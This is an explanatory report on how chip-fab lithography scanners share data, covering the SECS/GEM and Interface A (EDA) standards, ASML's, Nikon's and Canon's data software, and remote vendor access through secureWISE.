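The original design of HSMS neither encrypts messages nor checks who is at the other end of the connection. Someone with access to the right part of the fab's network could in principle read a scanner's messages or send false ones. The messages also lack digital signatures, so an archived S6F11 isn't proof that a scanner sent it or that its wafer count hasn't been changed since. PDF Solutions (2026) calls a secure version of HSMS "long-overdue". SEMI's committee approved work on one in October 2025, but the first proposal failed in a vote in February 2026, according to SEMI's *Information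 & Control North America TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2026). The committee's agenda for May 2026 listed a revised proposal for another vote that year.

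## What does Interface A add?

Interface A is a separate channel that lets programs collect data from a machine but not control it. SEMI released the first version in 2005 and calls the standards behind it Equipment Data Acquisition, or EDA. (Chip designers also use EDA to mean electronic design automation.) SECS/GEM usually connects a machine to a single host, while EDA lets several programs each request the data they need.

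### Why fabs wanted a second channel

Cimetrix's *A brief introduction into the SEMI Interface A*, a set of slides, explains that fabs were moving fault detection from checks on finished lots to checks during processing, and run-to-run control from one correction per lot to one per wafer. Both changes required more readings, and engineers wanted to choose new ones without waiting weeks or months for someone to approve a change to the host's connection. The alternatives at the time, custom interfaces and each vendor's own data collection system, were expensive.

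A program that connects to the machine through EDA (an EDA client) can't start a lot, send a recipe or change a setting. A badly written request therefore can't give the machine a wrong command, so a fab can let engineers make their own requests more freely. However, Cimetrix's *Introduction to the SEMI Standards* (2020) warns that too many requests can still overload the machine's interface computer and reduce throughput. For this reason, EDA includes an overload warning message and lets the machine cut back data collection, which GEM does not.

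EDA doesn't use SECS messages, as Kontron AIS's *SEMI E134* points out, so the two channels can work independently. A fab can also add EDA to an older machine by running the software on an external computer. That computer could only pass on data it got from the machine, so an old scanner wouldn't necessarily provide any new readings.

### From connection to data

Under E132, the client first requests a session with the machine. It sends a client ID and encrypted proof of its identity, and the machine checks them against an access control list. The list determines which data and operations each client may use. To simplify managing these permissions, an administrator can define roles such as "technician" and "engineer" and assign clients to them. The client also gives the machine a network address to send the data to, so the program that receives the data can be different from the one that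 requests them.

The identity check works only over an encrypted connection, because it relies on security certificates. Cimetrix reported in 2020 that most EDA connections were unencrypted, presumably because fabs trusted their internal networks and certificates were extra work. On an unencrypted connection, the machine can't verify who the client is, so a program that used an authorised client's ID could presumably get that client's access.

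Next, the client requests a description of the machine. E120 arranges the machine's parts in a tree, and E125 specifies which data are available from each part. A simplified tree for a scanner with two wafer tables might look like this:

```
Scanner (equipment)
  Measuring station (module)
    Alignment sensor (device)
    Level sensor (device)
  Exposure station (module)
    Dose sensor (device)
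  Wafer table 1 (subsystem)
    Wafer position (material location)
  Wafer table 2 (subsystem)
    Wafer position (material location)
  Reticle stage (subsystem)
```

A module can process wafers, while a subsystem can hold a wafer but not process it. Under E120, measuring counts as processing on measurement equipment. The wafer tables are separate branches here because they move between the two stations, but a vendor might arrange them differently.

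Each available value is called a parameter and comes with an explanation, a data type and, where it applies, a unit. The client can therefore learn without a manual that a number is the height of wafer table 1 in nanometres. The tree can also contain the model and revision of each part and the version of each piece of software. A client can ask to be notified whenever the description changes. A fab that kept the old descriptions would have a partial record of upgrades to the machine.

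The client then sends the machine a data collection plan, defined in E134, and activates it. A plan can contain three kinds of request:

- An event request asks for a report whenever something happens, such as the end of a wafer's exposure. The client chooses the parameters in the report.
- An exception request asks for errors, warnings and alarms. The vendor decides which parameters come with them.
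- A trace request asks for readings at regular intervals. It can include triggers, which are events or exceptions that start and stop the readings.

The machine sends reports until the client deactivates the plan or becomes unavailable. It can also save up reports and send them together every few minutes, which greatly reduces the overhead. A client can skip the plan and ask for current values directly, but it can't use EDA to recover readings that nobody requested at the time, even if the scanner has stored them.

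The machine doesn't wait for the client to confirm a data report, so an EDA archive can have gaps that neither program detects, in addition to any gaps from overload. In the SECS/GEM example, by contrast, the scanner requested a reply from the host to its message about the finished lot.

### Common names for the data

E120 and E125 leave vendors a lot of freedom, so two machines could describe the same event in different ways. SEMI approved E164 in 2012 to make the descriptions consistent. It specifies names for the events, parameters and exceptions in the GEM300 standards and requires every part in the tree to have a meaningful description.

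E164 also requires each process module to support E157, the standard for module process tracking. Under E157, a module reports when it starts and finishes a recipe and each step within it. In an etching machine, the steps might be gas flow, etching and pumping out the chamber. The steps are less obvious in a scanner, where a vendor could treat the whole exposure as one step or each field as a separate step. Treating each field as a step would make it much easier to match readings to fields.

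A scanner that complied with E164 would have to offer the history of each wafer's location and the progress of its recipe. E164's common names cover jobs, carriers, wafers and machine states, but not dose, focus or alignment, so a scanner could comply without offering any of those three.

### A data collection plan for one lot

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the wafer table follows its planned path during exposure. The engineer sets up this invented plan before the scanner exposes lot L7731:

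| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Trace | Table height, tilt in two directions and field number, 10 times a second |
| Start trigger | Event "wafer exposure started" |
| Stop trigger | Event "wafer exposure finished" |
| Event request | At "wafer exposure finished", report the lot, wafer, recipe and reticle |
| Exception request | Report any levelling error |

A fast scanner spends roughly 12 seconds on each wafer. If exposure takes 10 of those seconds, the trace yields 100 readings of each of four parameters, or 400 values per wafer. The scanner rejected 2 of the lot's 25 wafers before exposure, so the trace never started for them. The other 23 yield 23 × 400 = 9,200 values. The event reports add 23 × 4 = 92, for a total of 9,292 values, plus any exceptions.

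This is a tiny amount of data, but it may not be enough to answer the engineer's question. The trace has only about one reading per field, as a SECS/GEM trace at the same rate would, and that is too few to show vibration. At 100 readings a second, the trace would have about ten readings per field and 92,000 values for the lot.

The plan also leaves out the table's intended height. In the earlier focus example, a trace of the actual height would show that the table dropped 31 nanometres, but not that it should have dropped 34. If the vendor offered the intended height as a parameter, adding it as a fifth would raise the trace to 11,500 values at the original rate.

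GEM has no start and stop triggers for traces, so the original trace would run all day and produce almost 3.5 million values, many of them from times when the scanner was idle. A host could instead wait for the exposure event and then request a trace with a fixed number of samples, but it would miss the first fields while it and the scanner exchanged messages.

EDA's second version also lets a trigger have a condition. For example, the engineer could start the trace only if the wafer's slot number is below 4. If the scanner exposed the wafers in slots 1, 2 and 3, the trace would have 1,200 values.

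### Comparison with SECS/GEM

| | SECS/GEM | EDA, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Control and data collection | Data collection only |
| Clients | Usually one host | Several at once |
| Trace rate | Typically 1 to 10 readings a second | Typically 10, sometimes 20 |
| Description of the data | Partial, so engineers need the vendor's manual | Full, organised by machine part |
| Access rights | A host needs only the device ID | Set for each client, but identity checks require encryption |
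| Time to change what is collected | Often weeks | Minutes |

The difference in trace rate between GEM and EDA is smaller than Cimetrix's slides suggest. The slides give a typical maximum of one reading a second for GEM, but many machines can manage the 10 that Lindsey mentions. Rubow's *Cached Data* (2020) describes 10 readings a second as typical for EDA, with a couple of clients using 20. The slides also list 100 readings a second for critical parameters, but as a rate engineers wanted.

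The total volume matters more than the rate of any one reading. Cimetrix says leading chipmakers have asked for 1,000 to 2,000 parameters from some process chambers, each read 5 to 20 times a second, and for a total of nearly 50,000 values a second from the interface. The invented plan needs 40 values a second while the scanner is exposing.

The EUV light source described earlier fires 50,000 pulses a second, so recording one value per pulse would use the entire capacity of 50,000 values a second during exposure. An ordinary trace at 20 readings a second would record only one pulse in 2,500. EDA allows a parameter to be an array, so a vendor could get around this by grouping all the pulse readings from one field into a single parameter, but it would have to choose to do so.

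SECS-II messages are binary, while the first two versions of the newer standard, EDA, write numbers as text with labels in XML. This makes EDA messages easier for programmers to work with but much larger. EDA's main advantages are that engineers can see what data is available, choose it themselves and change their selection quickly.

Most of these comparisons come from Cimetrix and PDF Solutions, which sell software for both channels. The advantages follow from how the standards work, but the time savings depend on the fab. A fab that reviewed every EDA plan as carefully as a change to the host would lose much of the benefit.

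### Three versions

EDA consists of several standards that SEMI revises separately. A client and a machine can't communicate fully unless they use matching editions, so the industry agrees on fixed sets of editions, called freezes. SEMI (2020) published a guide to these sets, E178, and revised it in November 2025.

In 2006, the industry adopted the first freeze, called 1105 after its date of November 2005. The second, 0710, followed in 2010 and added trigger conditions and a way for clients to look up the machine's network addresses. Both use XML text sent over HTTP/1.1, an older version of the protocol that web browsers use. Vendors upgrade at different times, so a fab may need software for both.

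Work on a third freeze was under way by 2018, when Fuchigami's *Next-Generation SEMI Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA) Standards* described the plan to replace the XML messages. The new version uses Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format, and sends the messages over HTTP/2 with gRPC, a system that lets one program call functions in another. The client and the machine can both send messages over one connection, so the machine no longer has to open its own connection to deliver data.

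Freeze 3 also supports cached data, where the machine stores fast readings and sends them in batches. PDF Solutions' *Why EDA Freeze 3 is Important to Fabs and Equipment Suppliers* lists this among the main improvements. Caching could make it practical to collect readings within each field on a scanner, if the vendor offered them.

The new version may improve security on unencrypted connections too. PDF Solutions' *EDA Freeze 3 Update* (2022) explains that the first two freezes have no passwords. SEMI had already added passwords to E132 for the new version, but a security review found problems with how they worked. The update describes a proposed remedy that would let the client open a session without sending its password. The machine would send the client a challenge value, both sides would combine it with a scrambled form of the password, and the machine would open the session if the results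 matched. This would prove that the client knew the password, but it wouldn't stop someone from reading the data in transit.

The third freeze is years behind schedule. In 2022, PDF Solutions warned that the freeze might not be ready until spring 2024. By February 2026, the best case was publication late that year, according to PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Winter 2026 Update* (2026). SEMI had already issued December 2025 editions of the core standards with the new message format, but the revision of E164 failed votes in February and May. PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026) says that Freeze 3 can't be complete until E164 passes. The hardest part is describing the GEM300 functions in the new format. The committee planned to consider another revision in October (SEMI, 2026), but SEMI does not appear to have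 announced the outcome.

### Adoption, and the lack of evidence about scanners

Leading fabs now expect EDA on new equipment. Cimetrix's *SEMI EDA/Interface A Standards Overview* says that all fabs require the second freeze. In 2025, Silicon Semiconductor called that freeze the current stable version. Agileo Automation (2026) describes it as widely used and says EDA is becoming mandatory for equipment in the most advanced fabs. Cimetrix and Agileo both sell EDA software, and an Agileo director wrote the Silicon Semiconductor article, so both companies have an interest in making EDA sound unavoidable. None of these sources gives the number of machines that use EDA.

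Interest is also growing in China. In June 2026, SEMI's Chinese committee set up its own EDA task force, and one of the task force's two leaders works for the equipment maker AMEC (SEMI, 2026).

No public source appears to show which scanners offer EDA, or which parameters they provide. The nearest thing to evidence is Cimetrix's 2020 statement that EDA was available on every type of equipment needed for the most advanced processes. That should include scanners, but Cimetrix doesn't name any. A SEMI article mentions ASML's use of focus, alignment and levelling data and quotes someone from another company on the spread of EDA, but it doesn't say that ASML obtained those data through EDA.

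The attendance list in SEMI's *Information & Control North America TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2026) includes the equipment makers Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and SCREEN, but not the scanner makers ASML, Nikon or Canon. This doesn't establish whether their scanners implement Interface A, because the list covers only one meeting and a company can implement a standard without helping to write it.

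The same minutes list work on common data for etching, deposition, ion implantation and vacuum components, but not lithography, under a related standard for publishing equipment data. Unless SEMI adds lithography, vendors and their customers will continue to negotiate what a scanner's EDA interface contains. Cimetrix advises vendors to include as many sensors as possible, and to include data even if they doubt it will be useful. It also admits that some early EDA interfaces offered little more than SECS/GEM did.

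### Who can receive the data

EDA sends data only to clients with permission to connect. Cimetrix's slides say these clients can be programs from the chipmaker, a third party or the equipment supplier. A scanner vendor could therefore use a client to collect diagnostic information, for example. Cimetrix's *EDA Overview* lists "e-diagnostics", the diagnosis of equipment over a network, as one of the intended uses.

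Nothing in the standard makes the machine send data to the vendor automatically. The machine comes with an administration tool that lets the fab set access rights after installation. A vendor's client would need an entry in the access control list, an active plan and a network route to the machine. The vendor can put ready-made plans on the machine before delivery, but these collect nothing until a client activates them.

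The fab can also use the administration tool to see which clients have permission and which have open sessions. That would reveal a vendor's EDA client, but not data that leave the scanner in other ways. The vendor wrote the scanner's software, so it can read the data inside the scanner without EDA.

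## What software do ASML, Nikon and Canon supply for scanner data?

ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell programs that collect scanner data, combine them with measurements of exposed wafers and calculate better settings. These programs exchange recipes, correction files, logs and measurement results, but none of the companies appears to have published the file formats. SEMI's standards can carry such a file, just as SECS/GEM carries a recipe as a single block, but they don't define its contents.

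In 2001, ASML and KLA-Tencor, a maker of measuring instruments, introduced an early package of this kind, called Metrology Data Interfaces (ASML, 2001). A fab exposed test wafers on an ASML machine and measured their overlay on a KLA-Tencor instrument. The package sent the raw results back to the ASML machine, which fitted a model to them and calculated whether it needed recalibrating. Previously, the lithography machine had made these measurements itself and couldn't expose wafers while doing so. The package worked only with ASML's PAS 5500 machines running software release 8.4 or later, and with certain KLA-Tencor models.

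A link of this kind can break when either company changes its software. Henk Niesing of ASML points out in SEMI's *Interface A*, an article on data in chip factories, that the two sides' versions must still match after one of them updates its machine.

An update can also change the meaning of stored data. For example, the third number in a record might be the average dose before an update and the largest dose error afterwards. An engineer with only the latest definition would misread every older record. Canon's patent *Information processing system, information processing method, and memory medium* (Itai, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with a database that keeps a history of its data definitions.

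### One correction, from measurement to recipe

Much of this software is used for run-to-run control. For example, an invented recipe, M7-VIA2, might include a correction that shifts the pattern 2.0 nanometres to the right.

1. The scanner exposes lot L7731 with this correction and records the value.
2. An instrument measures overlay on three of the wafers. The new layer is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres too far to the right, an average of 1.2.
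3. The vendor's program matches these results to the scanner's record of the lot, the layer and the correction used.
4. The program calculates a new correction. Some of the error may be chance variation, so it removes only three quarters, or 0.9 nanometres. The new correction is 1.1 nanometres.
5. The program sends this value to the scanner, either in the recipe or in a separate file that the recipe uses.
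6. The scanner applies it to the next lot. If nothing else has changed, that lot's error should be about 0.3 nanometres.

The third step matters because measurements arrive late. A scanner that takes 12 seconds per wafer exposes a 25-wafer lot in five minutes. If developing and measuring lot L7731 takes 40 minutes, the scanner could expose eight more lots in that time, and any that use the same recipe will have the same error.

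If the fab next measures one of those lots and again finds an error of 1.2 nanometres, the program should subtract 0.9 from the 2.0 that the scanner used for that lot, which gives 1.1 again. If it subtracts 0.9 from the current setting of 1.1 instead, the correction falls to 0.2 and the next lot will be 0.6 nanometres too far to the left. The program therefore needs the setting that the scanner used for each lot, not just the recipe's name.

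The alternative is feed-forward correction, which measures a wafer before exposure and corrects that same wafer. Scanners do this when they align a wafer. Feed-forward correction avoids the delay but can't detect errors that arise during exposure, so fabs use both methods.

### ASML

ASML's process-control software analyses data from measuring and inspection instruments and calculates corrections for each exposure, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025. If each correction had six values, a lot of 25 wafers with 96 fields each could need as many as 14,400 values, far too many to type into a recipe by hand.

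Many of the measurements come from ASML's YieldStar instruments. Some YieldStars measure overlay and focus before etching, when rework is still possible. Others measure overlay and line width in the final pattern after etching, when it is too late for rework and the results can only improve later wafers. ASML's software can also replace some measurements with predictions, as in the virtual metrology that MathWorks describes.

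According to SEMI, ASML has also worked with makers of etching machines on software that separates the measured errors into characteristic patterns and then adjusts both the scanner and the etcher.

ASML's applications run on its virtual computing platform (VCP), which combines data from lithography and measuring machines. The platform is installed in customers' factories, according to ASML's *D&E*, a job notice for a software engineer in Taiwan. It is supposed to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Production probably depends on the platform, since ASML sets such a strict target.

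Both fab and vendor staff use this software. ASML supplies "off-machine" programs that customers use for calibration, diagnostics, evaluation and automation. It also makes diagnostic tools for its own support engineers, according to its recruitment page. The annual report credits VCP with improving "transparency and collaboration", but doesn't specify who shares which data with whom. The job notice shows that ASML develops the platform and automates its installation and upgrades, but doesn't prove that ASML staff can read the production data stored there.

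ASML does obtain some production totals. In the annual report, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that by the end of 2025 customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA EUV machines, the company's newest type. ASML doesn't say where this figure came from. It could have come from VCP, ASML's remote service network or the customers.

ASML has also shown a program that looks for contaminated wafers by analysing measurements continuously during production. *Wafer contamination detection* (Hajiahmadi, Alonso and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with the existing method, in which contaminated wafers stop work and engineers analyse them away from the machine. The new program groups contaminated spots into clusters using unsupervised learning, so nobody has to label examples or specify the number of clusters in advance.

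The program can then combine several wafers in a heat map. In the demonstration, the map showed whether a spot appeared on one, two, three or four wafers, and the user could choose which lots or other groups to combine. A spot on all four probably comes from a particle on the wafer table. But a TWINSCAN has two tables, so a particle on one of them would show up on only about half the wafers unless the user separated the wafers by table.

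*Wafer contamination detector* (Alonso, 2023) describes the program as a prototype that the team built with KNIME, a tool for analysing data with little programming. Neither presentation reports how many contaminated wafers the program misses or how many clean ones it flags.

### Nikon

Nikon's scanner management platform is called Plug and Play Manager. In *Total lithography system based on a new application software platform*, Kono, Masaki and colleagues (2015) explain that chipmakers had begun to tune their scanners separately for each layer, so each scanner had to handle many sub-recipes and parameters at once. The platform manages these files, the recipes and the measurement results. It connects to the measuring instruments and the fab's host computer, calculates corrections from the measurements and sends them to the scanners automatically.

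Nikon also lists many separate programs and functions among its scanner options. Six of them bear directly on scanner data:

| Option | Function | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay Evaluation Program | Optimises alignment | A separate PC |
| RECELA | Calculates corrections for the expansion of a heated reticle and can send them to each scanner over a network | Not stated |
| Parameter Manager | Maintains recipe files and system parameters | Not stated |
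| Sub-Recipe File Transfer | Uploads and downloads files of exposure conditions in the same way as recipes | Not stated |
| APC Communication | Sends the scanner a correction for each wafer instead of each lot | Uses a "Machine Controller" between the scanner and the host |
| Data Acquisition System | Collects machine data according to the EDA standards | Not stated |

Nikon's Data Acquisition System is better evidence that scanners support Interface A than Cimetrix's general statement about advanced equipment. Nikon offers it for seven of the eight immersion models in its table, all except the S610C. The list doesn't include the parameters the system provides, so it's unclear whether a client could get dose or focus readings.

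Some options allow much more detailed exposure settings. One lets a recipe set dose, focus and tilt separately for up to 255 fields, more than twice the 96 on a typical wafer. If the dose varies by field, a record with a single dose for the whole wafer would be incomplete.

Another option, the Remote Control Station, lets one PC operate up to 100 scanners. A user can start exposures, change parameters, deal with errors and reset a machine. The customer buys a licence and safety hardware for each scanner, so this is evidently a tool for the fab's own staff, and "remote" may only mean outside the cleanroom. An operator's action in the log may therefore have been performed remotely.

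Nikon sells alignment stations for feed-forward correction. One type fits between the track and the scanner on the S625E and S636E. According to Nikon, it measures every wafer before exposure and sends the scanner alignment results for all the wafer's fields. The other type, the Litho Booster, is a separate machine that can do the same for other scanners in the fab.

Because the wafer isn't in the scanner at the time, these stations can measure more marks without slowing production. Yahiro, Sawamura and colleagues report in *Standalone alignment technology enabling feed-forward compensation of on-product overlay errors* (2019) that closely spaced measurements help correct strong distortion at the wafer's edge and match the characteristic errors of different scanners. The station can also correct the position errors that arise when processing makes marks asymmetric.

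The next model, the Litho Booster 1000, is due in January 2027. Nikon (2026) says it measures about 35% more accurately than its predecessor and is about 10% more productive, but gives no absolute figures. The station can work alongside other vendors' scanners, so at least some of its correction data must be in a form they can use. Nikon's *Alignment Stations* calls the Litho Booster an "open platform" for process control but doesn't explain the data format. Canon has developed the MS-001, a stand-alone instrument for the same purpose.

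Nikon's descriptions present these products as tools for the customer. They don't indicate whether Nikon's own engineers can see the data.

### Canon

Canon's main data product is Lithography Plus, which it launched on 5 September 2022 (Canon, 2022). Canon installs the servers, and the fab's staff use the software through a web browser on their own PCs. One database server handles 10 machines and one application server handles 10 database servers, so a full system can cover 100 machines (Canon, *Lithography Plus*). At launch, the software supported only two models, the FPA-6300ES6a scanner, which uses 248-nanometre light, and the FPA-5550iZ2 stepper.

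The software collects the machines' status, regular maintenance results and the causes of downtime. A dashboard shows all the fab's connected machines together, which helps staff decide when to service them or replace parts. The software also checks for trends or readings that suggest a problem is developing. If a machine stops, the software tries to restart it, and if that fails, it shows the operator repair instructions.

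Canon's software can also change how the machine prints by optimising a recipe's settings for alignment and line width. It does this using a collection of successful recipes that Canon has built up, though Canon doesn't explain how much of the collection came from customers' fabs. The software can also simulate how a change would affect throughput, alignment, focus or overlay, and it can exchange data with the fab's process-control system.

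Canon is more specific than ASML and Nikon about when its own staff see the data. An optional remote service shares a machine's status with Canon's engineers over a secure network between the customer and a Canon service office. Canon's *Remote services support increased production of semiconductor devices in the IoT era* quotes unnamed customers who praise the software for helping them manage several machines remotely from one place and recover from faults more efficiently.

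An older Canon patent application, *Information processing method and information processing apparatus for transmitting data* (Itai, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2011), describes a computer that receives requests for a machine's data from other terminals and can accept or reject each one. Canon's public description of Lithography Plus doesn't mention whether the software works this way.

Research that Canon published in 2021 probably led to parts of Lithography Plus, which offered anomaly detection and automatic recovery a year later. Sugiyama and colleagues were developing machine-learning models to detect or predict abnormal behaviour from a machine's logs, with an automated recovery procedure for each kind of abnormality. They were also using design information and records of past trouble to automate fault-tree analysis, which works back from a failure to its possible causes. They wanted to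 reduce the need for expert visits, which had become difficult during the pandemic.

Takiguchi, who also worked on the 2021 study, and Kita give an example of how an engineer might use the data without machine learning. The engineer opens a graph of stage synchronization errors, which show how well the reticle and wafer moved together, and sees that lot BBB is worse than the others. Selecting BBB brings up its individual wafers next to those of lots CCC and EEE, which used the same recipe. Every wafer in BBB has a larger error. A table of settings shows that the scanner moved faster for BBB, so the engineer suspects that the higher speed caused the larger errors.

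In a second example, only the first wafer of a lot has unusual alignment results, and the table shows a different alignment offset. Takiguchi and Kita attribute the unusual results to the offset. But if the offset applied to the whole lot, it wouldn't by itself explain why the other wafers were normal. The software finds differences between lots, but the engineer still has to work out whether a difference caused the fault.

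### How Canon matches the names in a log

The comparison above works only if each reading has the right lot and wafer attached. Canon's 2017 patent application, *Data transmission method, non-transitory storage medium, data transmission device, lithography apparatus*, deals with a machine and the fab's host using different names for the same thing.

In the application's example, the host sends a job called TEST_LOT, and the machine gives it the internal number 1. The first wafer is called TEST_LOT_W1 outside the machine and number 1 inside it. The parts of the machine that communicate with the host or handle arriving wafers have both names. Many other control units never exchange data with the outside, so their log entries contain only the internal numbers, which the host cannot interpret.

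Canon could have rewritten the software of every control unit to include the external names. The application describes a simpler method, which leaves those programs as they are and adds the names when the data leave the machine. Its first claim covers the basic procedure:

1. Store a table that pairs each external identifier with the internal one.
2. When a log entry contains an internal identifier, look up the external identifier in the table.
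3. Add the external identifier to the entry and transmit it.

The software fills in the table from log entries that contain both a name and its number. At 00:00:10, for example, the "Create Job" entry pairs TEST_LOT with job 1, and ten seconds later the "WaferIN" entry pairs TEST_LOT_W1 with wafer 1. The software can then translate later entries that contain only the numbers.

The second and third claims deal with repeated internal numbers. The numbers restart after reaching a maximum, so a machine that runs long enough will reuse them. In the application's example, wafer 1 is LOT_0001_W1 on 1 January 2016 and LOT_1000_W1 on 1 February. The table therefore also stores the time of each pairing, and the software chooses the pairing closest in time to the log entry. An entry for wafer 1 made ten seconds after the February pairing belongs to LOT_1000_W1.

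This rule could fail if an entry appeared long after its wafer had left. An entry about the January wafer dated 20 January would be 19 days from its own pairing but only 12 days from the February one, so a program reading the stored log in February would match it to the wrong wafer. That should be rare, because a scanner normally finishes with a wafer within minutes.

Other claims cover sending each entry as soon as the machine records it, or reading entries from the stored log later. With the second method, a fab could add names to old logs if the entries containing both names still existed.

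The software transmits only the types of log entry on a stored list, so the external program needn't receive the whole log. The application suggests using the transmitted data for production control, fault detection, failure prediction and feedback. The software can run on the machine's control computer or on a connected server. The application doesn't prove that Canon's products use this method, but Lithography Plus would need something similar to relate a machine's internal log to the fab's lots.

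### What is public about each vendor's software

| | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that go in | Scanner data, measurements and inspection results | Recipes, sub-recipes, parameters and measurements | Machine status, maintenance results, causes of downtime and recipe settings |
| Results that come out | Corrections for each exposure | Corrections for each wafer or field | Warnings, recovery steps, simulations and optimised recipe settings |
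| Where the software runs | VCP, in the customer's fab | A separate PC for one program; unclear for most others | Servers installed by Canon |
| Who can see the data | Customers; ASML's own access is unclear | Customers; Nikon's own access is unclear | Customers, and Canon's engineers when the remote service shares a machine's status |
| How long the software keeps data | Not public | Not public | Three months as standard |
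| File formats | Not public | Not public, but one option follows the EDA standards | Not public |

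## How do scanner data travel from the fab to the vendor?

A vendor's program in the fab can send data to the vendor only if it has a connection to the outside. ASML uses a private network called secureWISE, which links equipment makers with chip factories. The best public account of it comes from Eduard Gerhardt, a system engineer at ASML, who spoke in December 2025 at a conference held by the network's owner, PDF Solutions. According to his *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (2025), ASML has used secureWISE since 2005, and the network supports all of ASML's machines. Any ASML scanner can therefore use the network, but some may not, because the fab has to agree.

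ASML was looking for a remote connection by 1999, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, SEMI's short biography of an ASML employee. Zijlstra introduced the system to ASML's customers in 2005 and 2006, when a company called ILS owned it. PDF Solutions (2025) announced in February of that year that Telit, a later owner, had agreed to sell the system for $130 million.

### The path from the scanner to ASML

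Gerhardt's diagram shows the fab, ASML and a network called serviceNET, with a "last mile" for each company. In telecommunications, the last mile is the final stretch of a connection to a customer's site. The diagram also has the labels secureWISE, SSEE and CDL. PDF Solutions describes a secureWISE server in each fab that connects to serviceNET. According to the company's *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, SSEE stands for Scheduler Server Enterprise Edition, a program that collects files from many fabs on a schedule. No public source appears to explain CDL.

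ServiceNET works as a hub. Without one, every vendor would need a separate connection to every fab it serves. If 100 vendors all served the same 190 fabs, that would take 19,000 connections, while a hub needs only 290, one for each vendor or fab. According to *Data sharing and networking system for integrated remote tool access* (Perry, 2008), a patent that ILS filed in 2003, the hub keeps its users apart by ending each connection in its own isolated section and joining a vendor to a fab only if the access rules allow it. The hub contains no databases, so the data stay with the companies at either end.

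Suppose an ASML engineer wants a scanner's event log for the day it exposed the invented lot L7731. The patent and PDF Solutions' descriptions of the current product suggest these steps:

1. The engineer logs in with a password and a one-time code.
2. The hub checks whether ASML may connect to this fab and joins the two.
3. The server in the fab checks whether this engineer may download this kind of file from this scanner.
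4. The server copies the file from the scanner to a staging area, a protected computer inside the fab. The engineer has no direct access to the scanner.
5. The server scans the file for viruses and quarantines it if it finds any.
6. The server encrypts the file, sends it to ASML, and records who requested it and when.

ASML's arrangement may differ in detail. But the basic design has probably lasted, since Perry still led engineering for the network's owner in 2020, according to the programme for SEMI's *e-Diagnostic and Remote Access Services* (2020).

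The server can also collect live data. In the patent, a gateway in the fab reads the machine's SECS messages, converts them to XML and passes them on to authorised users, and it can store them too. In Perry's example, the system keeps compressed messages and hourly averages for 15 days, and five-second averages for one day. With those settings, the server would have no data left from a lot exposed three weeks ago, even if the vendor still had its copy.

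PDF Solutions suggests that fabs use the scheduler to move the original log files to a repository and erase them from the scanner, because a full disk could crash the machine. A log file missing from the scanner is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

### Reading data and acting on the machine

Gerhardt lists four ways in which ASML uses the connection. Some only read data, while others can change what the machine does.

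| Use | What ASML can do | Effect on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| File downloads (FTP) | Fetch files on request or on a schedule | Reads data |
| Web access (HTTP) | Monitor performance automatically, open pages on request, use an application | Mostly reads data; unclear for the application |
| Screen access (RTO) | View the machine's screen, or control it if the operator approves | Reads data when viewing, acts when controlling |
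| Commands (RAA) | Send authorised commands | Can act on the machine, depending on the command |

Gerhardt distinguishes central from local scheduled jobs for downloading files, presumably according to whether a computer at ASML or one in the fab starts the transfer. PDF Solutions says a vendor can use the scheduler to collect log files daily from all its machines worldwide. A vendor needs regular data like this for studies such as Berghuis's comparison of levelling errors across many customers' scanners. *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* (Abegglen, 2025), a talk by a PDF Solutions employee at the same conference, says an event can also start a transfer. A fault could therefore send a log to the vendor before anyone asks for it.

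*Web access.* Lithography machines need monitoring day and night, and Gerhardt stresses the need for low delay and enough bandwidth. A daily file arrives too late to warn of a fault that develops within an hour, so automated monitoring probably relies on web access, which is faster. Gerhardt doesn't say whether the web pages come from the scanner or from another computer in the fab, such as ASML's virtual computing platform.

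*Screen access.* RTO gives a live view of the machine's screen from a distance. Perry expands the abbreviation as "Remote Tool Operation" and Abegglen as "Real-Time Operations". ASML's version uses VNC, a common screen-sharing system. The patent describes separate sessions for viewing and for control, with only one person able to control the machine at a time. It also says that an operator, typically standing at the machine, gives the final approval. Gerhardt mentions operator approval only for control, so ASML may be able to view a screen without asking each time. A remote viewer might see lot or recipe names on the screen even if the fab never releases files containing them.

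*Commands.* Gerhardt doesn't expand RAA or give an example of a command. Abegglen describes a similar function that lets the vendor run only commands on an approved list. Such a list might include a command that shows free disk space but not one that restarts the computer. Gerhardt doesn't mention operator approval here, and it is unclear who approves ASML's list. The public sources also don't show whether any command on it could start, stop or disable a scanner.

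Files can also travel from the vendor to the fab. Gerhardt names software patches and upgrades as one purpose of the connection, and a new program can change a machine's behaviour more than a few minutes of remote control can. In Perry's design, uploads also pass through the staging area, and the administrator can block them while the machine is in the wrong state. Before replacing a file, the system saves the old one with a version number so that the fab can restore it. If a fab kept these versions, it would have a history of the software changes made this way.

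### Who sets the rules, and who keeps the log

The fab's administrator decides which files may leave. In Perry's patent, this person works for the chipmaker and chooses which users can reach which machines, which functions they can use, and when. The administrator can also hide files from a vendor by name or folder. These rules don't check what the files contain, so if the fab can't read a vendor's log format, it may approve a file without knowing everything in it.

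For live data, the administrator can set finer filters. One user might see a temperature only when it exceeds 50 degrees, while another sees only "high" or "low". Perry suggests using the second filter to hide the exact temperature from the fab's own staff, because the vendor may consider it a trade secret. A filter can also stop a vendor from combining data from several machines.

The fab's administrator can delegate some of this work, and according to Perry the delegate may be an employee of the vendor. *ILS Technology updates secureWISE secure collaboration platform* (2008), a report on a new version of the software, describes delegation to section heads and the people responsible for individual machines. So a fab may control access in principle even if nobody in its central IT department has looked at a particular request. No public document shows how the fabs that use ASML's scanners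 divide these duties.

The server's audit log records what each user did and when, including file transfers. The log described in the patent also includes logins and attempts to break the access rules. The 2008 version could list everyone who had used a particular machine remotely, with the dates, times and privileges. Abegglen says the current system can also record and replay a session, which would show what a remote engineer did on the screen.

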